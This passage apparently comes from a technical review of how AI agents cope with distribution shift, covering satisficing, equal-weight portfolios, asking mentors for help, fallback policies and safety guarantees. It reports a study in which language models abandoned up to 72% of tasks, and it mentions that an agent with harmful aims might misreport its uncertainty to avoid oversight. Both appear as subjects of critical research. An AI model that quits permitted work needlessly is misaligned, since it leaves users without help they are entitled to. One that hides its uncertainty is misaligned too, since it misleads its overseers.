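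Glukhov applies a similar idea to learned agents, suggesting that fundamental limits on learning might justify a "good enough" but stable aim. The suggestion is tentative, and Glukhov doesn't define "good enough" or offer a method for reaching it. Maximising an average can work for an agent that will face the same decision many times, but Glukhov argues elsewhere in the paper that it fails when the agent makes a choice only once.

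Suppose the designer in the example requires at least 4 points both in normal conditions and after the shift. B passes and A fails, whatever the value of p. B is also more stable, since its results differ by only 2 points between the two conditions, while A's differ by 60. If the designer instead requires an average of at least 6 points, A passes when p is below 6.7% and B passes when p is below 50%, so the designer needs only a rough estimate of p to choose B.

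The answer depends on the standard, though. With a minimum of 6 points in both conditions, no policy passes. None passes with a minimum of 4 points in all three conditions, including the storm, so the designer has to lower the standard or leave out the storm. Satisficing also gives no reason to prefer one passing policy to another. If a fourth policy earned 8 points normally and 5 after the shift, a satisficer that came across B first would still settle for B, which would be a waste.

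Glukhov's argument about single choices only partly supports B. If p is 1% and the craft will fly once, A still has a 99% chance of earning 10 points. Whether that is worth a 1% chance of −50 depends on how bad −50 is. If it represents losing the only craft, the designer may have set the score too high, and a lower one would make the average favour B as well.

### Equal shares against optimised portfolios

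Investors have tested a simple rule against optimisation for decades. The standard method of optimising a portfolio chooses the share w of money in each asset to maximise

w·μ − (k/2) × w·Σw

where μ contains the assets' expected returns, Σ describes how much their returns vary and move together, and k is the investor's dislike of risk. Investors don't know μ and Σ, so they estimate both from past returns. The simple rule ignores the past and puts the same amount into each of N assets.

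DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared dividing money equally among assets with 14 models for optimising a portfolio. They used seven datasets and tested on returns that had not been used to fit the models. None of the 14 was consistently better on return for the risk taken, the guaranteed return an investor would accept instead of the portfolio, or the amount of trading required. The gain from optimising was smaller than the loss from errors in the estimates.

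If an asset's yearly return has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, its average over 25 years still has a standard error of about 4 points. Among 20 independent assets of this kind that all have a true average return of 8%, the luckiest will typically appear to return more than 15% a year over those 25 years. An optimiser that relies on these averages will put a lot of money into that asset, although its expected return is still 8%. The investor also has to estimate 350 means, variances and covariances for 25 assets, and 1,325 for 50.

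Using figures typical of the US stock market, DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that the standard method and its extensions would need about 3,000 months of data to do better than dividing money equally among 25 assets, and about 6,000 months for 50 assets. The calculation accounts for errors in the estimates but assumes that the market doesn't change. No market stays the same for 3,000 months, or 250 years, so investors can never collect enough data from a single environment.

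Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington replied in *In Defense of Optimization* (2010) that the problem was the inputs, because the expected returns had been estimated from short, recent samples. When they used longer records, or simple but plausible assumptions about returns, the optimised portfolios usually did better than equal shares. An article in Benefits Canada that cites the reply makes the related objection that equal shares fail to use essential investment knowledge.

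The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. DeMiguel and colleagues show that optimising from limited data alone may gain nothing, and the reply shows that optimisation can be worthwhile if the investor adds sensible assumptions. Equal shares also rest on an assumption, because they are the best choice for an investor who believes that all the assets have the same expected return and risk and are equally correlated.

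The dispute is therefore weak evidence for satisficing. An investor who holds equal shares is following a simple rule, not setting a standard and accepting the first portfolio that meets it. Both sides also judge portfolios by their performance, and disagree only about how to get the best performance from limited data.

### Do limits justify a lower aim?

Someone who favours optimisation can object that robustness can itself be optimised. A designer who wants a policy that works in many conditions can maximise the average result over them, the worst result, or the range of conditions in which the policy meets a standard. In the example, a designer who chooses B because it averages 6 points for any p up to 50% is maximising that range.

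A fixed standard for what is good enough can itself be the result of optimisation. Suppose the options' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each look at an option subtracts 0.005 from the searcher's result. A searcher who accepts the first option above 0.9 needs ten looks on average. If the searcher already has an option worth exactly 0.9, one more look would improve on it by 0.005 on average, which equals the amount subtracted for looking. No other standard gives a better average result after these subtractions, so a satisficer who uses this one is also optimising.

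The objection is right in principle. But the searcher had to know the spread of values and the cost of looking, and the investor has to know how much the true returns differ to correct for assets that did well by luck. Satisficing is useful when designers lack such information, because they can set a standard without it.

Satisficing can also do better than picking the highest scorer when the measured score is unreliable. Suppose 99% of the policies a designer might try score 7 points both in the simulator and in deployment. The other 1% are flawed, and score 12 in the simulator because of an error in it, but −50 in deployment. A designer who accepts the first policy to score at least 6 picks a flawed one 1% of the time and averages 6.4 points in deployment. A designer who tries 100 policies and picks the highest scorer gets a flawed one 63% of the time and averages −29.

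Choosing the highest scorer is more dangerous than choosing the first candidate to pass only if flaws raise the simulated score. A designer could also reject implausibly high scores or test the winner in a second simulator, and then go on optimising, but would first have to suspect such errors.

If a limit on what any agent can achieve lowers the best attainable result, designers can still try to get as close to that result as possible, so the limit alone is no reason to change their aim. Researchers who prove limits on regret in changing environments also look for algorithms that come close to them, and Russell and Subramanian's bounded-optimal agent is the best one its hardware can run. In the example, B is the better choice when p is above 5.2%, whether or not learning has a fundamental limit.

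Limits can still weaken the case for further optimisation. If the best possible algorithm would lose 10% of the reward in the worst case and a simple one already loses 11%, better methods can improve the worst case by at most one percentage point. The effort may then be better spent on the measured score, the sensors or protection against rare disasters. The existence of limits is therefore not enough to justify Glukhov's proposal, but it is reasonable when the remaining gain is small compared with the effort of finding it, or when the policies that score highest are also more likely to fail badly after a shift.

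## Asking for help and holding back in unfamiliar situations

Varied training, worst-case optimisation and satisficing all settle an agent's policy before deployment. An agent can instead use its trained policy where conditions look familiar and do something more cautious elsewhere. Plaut recommends this for cases like the coffee robot and the vase, where the training data cannot show which action is right but a person can.

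### The rule and its threshold

At each step, the agent calculates a score u for how unfamiliar the situation is and compares it with a threshold τ:

- if u ≤ τ, follow the trained policy
- if u > τ and a mentor can answer in time, take the mentor's action
- if u > τ and no mentor can answer in time, use the fallback policy

A *mentor* is a person or system that can supply the right action, and a *fallback policy* is a safe behaviour that earns less reward.

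Suppose a landing earns 10 points, a crash loses 100, and the fallback of staying in orbit earns 0. If the trained policy would crash with probability p and otherwise land, following it earns 10 − 110p points on average. Asking a mentor who never crashes, but whose time is worth 2 points, earns a net 8, so the agent should ask if p is above about 1.8%. Without a mentor, it should stay in orbit if p is above about 9.1%.

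Agents rarely know p, but a threshold can work with any score that ranks risky situations above safe ones. Plaut and two colleagues tested 15 language models on multiple-choice questions. In models trained for chat, the probability a model gave its answer did not match how often it was right, but tended to be higher for correct answers. If a model gave 0.9 to every correct answer and 0.8 to every wrong one, both numbers could be misleading, but a threshold of 0.85 would still separate the two groups.

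In practice the groups overlap, so a threshold that prevents more harm also takes up more human time. For example, an agent might make 1,000 decisions a day, 20 of which its trained policy would get wrong, and its mentor might spend a minute on each request.

| Threshold | Needed requests | Unneeded requests | Mentor's time | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 0 | 0 minutes | 20 |
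| High | 10 | 20 | 30 minutes | 10 |
| Medium | 18 | 196 | 214 minutes | 2 |
| Low | 19 | 588 | 607 minutes | 1 |

If preventing an error is worth less than 3 minutes of the mentor's time, the agent should never ask. The high threshold is best between 3 and 23 minutes, the medium one between 23 and 393, and the low one above that.

There may be too few mentors for this. In an eight-hour day, one person could supervise 16 such agents at the high threshold but only two at the medium one. A shift that affects many agents at once, such as snow across a city full of delivery robots, would also multiply the requests when help matters most. Plaut replies that answering requests takes less time than constant supervision, and that developers should not deploy agents in high-stakes settings unless they can supervise them at least partly. Plaut expects commercial pressure to override this advice in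 some cases.

People may also answer too slowly for a fast agent such as Haider and colleagues' robot arm, which would need a fallback while it waits.

### Fallbacks that are not safe

Stopping may be safe for a robot arm, but a car that stops in a motorway lane may cause a crash. If the fallback in the lander example had a 5% chance of losing 100 points, it would be worth −5 instead of 0, and an agent without a mentor should follow its trained policy until p reached 13.6%. Designers therefore have to assess the fallback in each situation as carefully as the trained policy.

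A self-driving car could slow down and pull onto the hard shoulder, but only where there is one. It may need to decide before it enters a tunnel, while it can still pull over. Software agents face the same problem partway through a task. An agent that stops after deleting an old database but before installing the new one may do more harm than one that carries on.

A shift can also make a fallback unsafe. Ice lengthens a car's braking distance, so a fallback manoeuvre that engineers tested on dry roads may fail on the icy roads that trigger it.

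### Asking for help in CoinRun

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested help-seeking on a CoinRun agent that kept running to the right-hand wall after the coin had moved. They trained a second agent on levels with moved coins to act as the mentor. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the mentor chose its action for that one step. The researchers did not penalise requests, and compared methods by the reward the agent earned at the same rate of asking.

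Five of the methods used the policy's own action scores. In one, the agent asked for help when its most probable action had a low probability. The researchers recorded these scores in training and set thresholds at percentiles of them, so a threshold at the 20th percentile led the agent to ask on about 20% of steps. With all five methods, the agent earned more reward than it did without help. But it usually asked after it had reached the wall, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of the level.

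Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, a detector related to support-vector methods. It learns to map normal observations into as small a sphere as possible and scores new ones by their distance from the centre. When they applied it to the agent's internal representation of the screen, it did better than the five action-based methods. However, it only matched an agent that asked for help at random, with the same probability at every step. The researchers suspect that random asking did well because some requests came early, before the agent had passed the coin.

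To find out how much better an agent could do, they trained a controller directly on the test levels to choose between the agent and the mentor at each step. A real designer could not do this because it requires access to the deployment environment. The controller earned more reward than any other method and more than the mentor playing alone. When it could see the screen, it asked for help on 11.4% of steps with the coin present and never when the coin was absent.

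A controller given only the agent's internal representation asked for help on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it. It asked mainly near ledges, where many of the coins were. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's network did not represent the coin, since running right had been enough to earn the reward. A detector that relies on such a network cannot register that the coin has moved, however well it measures unfamiliarity.

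In a 2026 follow-up that Plaut describes, Czempin and colleagues let the mentor keep control for the rest of the level after the first request. They compared each method with an agent that decided at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask for help. Two simple rules did best: asking when the most probable action had a low probability, and asking at each step with a small fixed probability. Neither Deep SVDD nor an *ensemble*, which combines several networks, beat the agent that decided at random at the start.

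If an agent asks for help with a fixed probability at each step, it becomes more likely to have asked the longer it runs. With a probability of 0.5%, the agent has a 22% chance of having asked after 50 steps and a 92% chance after 500. An agent that collects the coin quickly will probably never ask, while one stuck at the wall almost certainly will. Trinh and colleagues had used this rule as their random baseline, so it did well in both studies. The rule based on action probabilities did worse than this baseline in 2024, perhaps because a request at the wall then brought only one step of help. In the follow-up, the mentor had the rest of the level to go back for the coin.

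Plaut and colleagues hypothesise that the sophisticated detectors failed because a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than researchers usually test them on. This fits the 2024 result that Deep SVDD did little better than the action-based rules when it used the raw image, in which the coin takes up very few pixels.

The timer's success also depends on the wrong goal being harmless. An agent at the wall has lost only time, so it can still finish the level if it asks for help late. If touching the wall killed the agent, the request would often come too late. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a more harmful case, in which an agent that had learned to follow an expert player went on to follow an "anti-expert". The agent lost a lot of reward, whereas doing nothing would usually have scored 0 or 1. Plaut proposes a version of CoinRun in which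 reaching the wrong goal is fatal, which would test whether a method can ask for help before the harm is done.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that tests, in several kinds of environment, how well an agent decides when to hand control to an expert. The agent can't practise with the expert during training, so it has to decide without having seen what the expert can do.

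### Language models that can quit

Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, studied a simpler form of caution: abandoning the task. They tested 12 language models on 144 tasks from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which another language model simulates tools such as bank accounts, smart locks and medical records. The users' requests are innocent but leave out information the agent needs to act safely, and the simulator is designed to create conditions in which mistakes are likely.

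Each model did every task under three sets of instructions. The first set did not mention quitting, and the second told the agent that it could quit at any time. The third required it to quit if it could not rule out harm from any of its possible next actions, or if it lacked the information to act safely. The third set also told it not to quit if a definitely safe action was available or if it could safely gather more information.

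In one task, the user asked the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contained two addresses. With the standard instructions, the agent assumed the first address was correct and sent the money. With permission to quit, it recognised the ambiguity but still sent the money. With the detailed instructions, it stopped and asked which address to use.

A language model, Qwen3-32B, scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. On average, the detailed instructions raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Permission alone raised safety by 0.17 and lowered helpfulness by 0.01. The table shows the effect of the detailed instructions on six of the models.

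| Model | Safety, standard → detailed | Helpfulness, standard → detailed | Tasks abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 → 1.14 | 1.06 → 1.12 | 19% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.88 → 1.30 | 1.05 → 0.92 | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

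The averages combine two groups of models with different results. The six proprietary models gained 0.64 points in safety and lost 0.10 in helpfulness, while the six open-weight entries gained 0.15 in safety and 0.04 in helpfulness. One of the open-weight entries was a second version of Qwen 3 32B with extended reasoning.

Higher safety scores are partly a result of the scoring method. An agent that takes no risky action gets the full 3 points, so one that abandoned every task immediately would score perfectly. The result therefore depends on the helpfulness scores too. Claude 4 Sonnet could abandon 72% of its tasks with almost no loss of helpfulness because its original helpfulness score was only about 1, which means a small chance of having done what the user wanted. The study did not test routine tasks that an agent usually completes, where unnecessary quitting would reduce helpfulness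 much more.

The study also lacks a control prompt that tells the agent to be careful without mentioning quitting. Plaut, who supervised the work, acknowledges that the improvement may come from the general emphasis on safety rather than the option to quit, and plans to add this comparison. The results come from a single benchmark, and the model that scored the runs was one of those tested.

An agent that decides when to quit or ask for help could also misreport its uncertainty. Plaut accepts that an agent with harmful aims would probably avoid asking, and says the approach is not meant to catch such agents after deployment. The idea is to train the agent to be uncertain about its objective, so that asking helps it find out what people want. That would remove the motive to hide uncertainty only if the training worked. The CoinRun agent shows that even an agent with no motive to mislead can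 give a false impression of confidence. A separate detector with its own view of the environment could help in both cases, but would still miss some shifts.

### A guarantee with a mentor

An agent can't safely learn by trial and error which actions are disastrous, as the "Heaven or Hell" example illustrated, but it can learn this from a mentor. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that never observes its reward and learns only from the mentor's answers. Let μ(s, a) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action a in situation s. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run is the product of these probabilities.

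The researchers assume *local generalisation*, which means that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one:

| μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′)) | ≤ L × distance(s, s′)

Here m(s) is the mentor's action in s, and L is a constant. If L is 0.1 and two situations are 0.01 apart, taking the mentor's action for one situation in the other adds at most 1 in 1,000 to the risk.

This assumption alone is not enough. The researchers prove that if an agent asks ever more rarely as runs get longer, its chance of causing a catastrophe approaches certainty in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. Suppose situations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, L is 1, and the range is divided into 10,000 sections, each with its own safe action. An agent that asks 1,000 times in a million steps has no advice for at least 9,000 sections and will guess wrong in about half of those. Each wrong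 action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, but the agent takes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy follows a simple enough pattern and the agent knows what kind of pattern it is. If it knows that the mentor brakes whenever an obstacle is closer than some fixed distance, it can estimate that distance from a few answers. The theorem measures simplicity by the *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations for which the possible policies cover every combination of actions. For the braking rules it is 1, because no such rule brakes for a distant obstacle but not for a nearer one. This version of the theorem also requires that the situations not be too concentrated in a small range. That requirement is unnecessary if simplicity is measured by the Littlestone dimension, which is stricter.

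The agent keeps a set of candidate policies and favours those that have agreed with the mentor. At each step, one of them proposes an action. The agent looks for the most similar past situation in which it asked for help and the mentor took that action. If that situation is more than a distance ε away, the agent asks for help. Otherwise it takes the proposed action, which adds at most L × ε to the risk even if the mentor would have acted differently. The agent also occasionally asks for help at random to keep testing its candidates.

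Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. Their agent gets no second attempt, and some of its actions may have permanent effects. Over T steps, both its number of requests and the reward it loses compared with the mentor grow at most at about the rate

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

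where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The share of steps on which the agent asks therefore falls towards zero, and its average reward approaches the mentor's.

The share of steps on which the agent asks for help falls slowly unless n, the number of dimensions, is very small. Ignoring constants, the formula allows requests on about 3% of steps in a run of a million if n is 1, 10% if n is 2 and 53% if n is 10. With ten dimensions, it would take 10²² steps for the share to fall to 10%. The agent needs advice near every situation it might meet, and halving ε in ten dimensions multiplies the number of small regions to cover by about 1,000. Plaut and colleagues suggest that collecting a set of examples before deployment could considerably reduce the number of requests.

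The guarantee also assumes that the mentor answers every request immediately, that the agent sees the complete state of its environment, and that the mentor's policy stays the same. If someone crosses a lander's wires and the readings don't show it, the agent will treat the situation as familiar and follow advice that is now wrong. The agent does only about as well as the mentor, so it will be unsafe if the mentor is.

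The hardest assumption to meet is that the agent can measure the similarity between situations exactly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has. The measure also has to reflect what matters for the decision. On an X-ray, a 3-millimetre spot and a 3.1-millimetre spot usually carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk rose sharply above 3 millimetres, the measure would have to rate them as very different. In CoinRun, a measure based on pixels would rate two screens as almost identical even if the coin had moved.

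### A guarantee without a mentor

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with a fallback that always earns 0. At each step the agent either follows its trained policy, which can earn at most 1 but may lose any amount, or abstains. If it abstains, it learns nothing about what the trained policy would have earned.

If a trained policy earns a positive reward in one completely familiar situation, and its reward changes by at most L for each unit of distance between situations, then at a distance d from the familiar situation it can lose at most L × d. The agent can limit its losses by staying close to the familiar situation while it explores.

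For a run of T steps, the algorithm lets the agent explore within a distance of ln T from the familiar situation, which is 13.8 for a million steps and 27.6 for a trillion. It divides this region into small cells. In each cell, the agent follows its trained policy until the results show that the average reward there is negative, allowing for noise and for differences within the cell, and from then on it abstains there. Outside the region it always abstains, even where the trained policy would have done well. The region stays the same during a run, but an agent that doesn't know how long it will operate can work in phases, each twice as long as the last, and explore further in each.

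The average loss per step, compared with the best possible choice between acting and abstaining, falls to zero as runs get longer. Liaw and Plaut also prove that such caution is necessary. If very distant situations are common enough, an agent that always tries its policy on the first situation it meets can have an infinite expected loss. But if every situation in a run of T steps lies at a distance of T, no algorithm, however cautious, can guarantee that the average loss falls to zero, because the trained policy might be excellent or disastrous there and the agent has no low-risk way to find out.

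The guarantee is weak in short runs. With one dimension, L equal to 1 and constants ignored, the bound for a million steps is about 1.9 points per step, whereas an agent that always abstained would lose at most 1 point per step on average. For a trillion steps, the bound falls to about 0.08 points per step, plus the reward missed outside the region.

The proof requires each situation to be an independent draw from one fixed distribution. Deployment may differ from training, but it can't change further while the agent is working, and the agent's actions can't affect which situations it meets next. The agent must know L and how noisy its rewards are, and it must measure distances exactly. The fallback must be safe everywhere, so the proof doesn't cover a car whose only fallback is to stop on the motorway.

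The model also has no permanent disasters. With L equal to 1 and a run of a million steps, the agent loses about 14 points for a mistake inside the region. It can make up for this by doing well later, but it could not make up for a fatal crash. Liaw and Plaut suggest that future models include states the agent can never escape.
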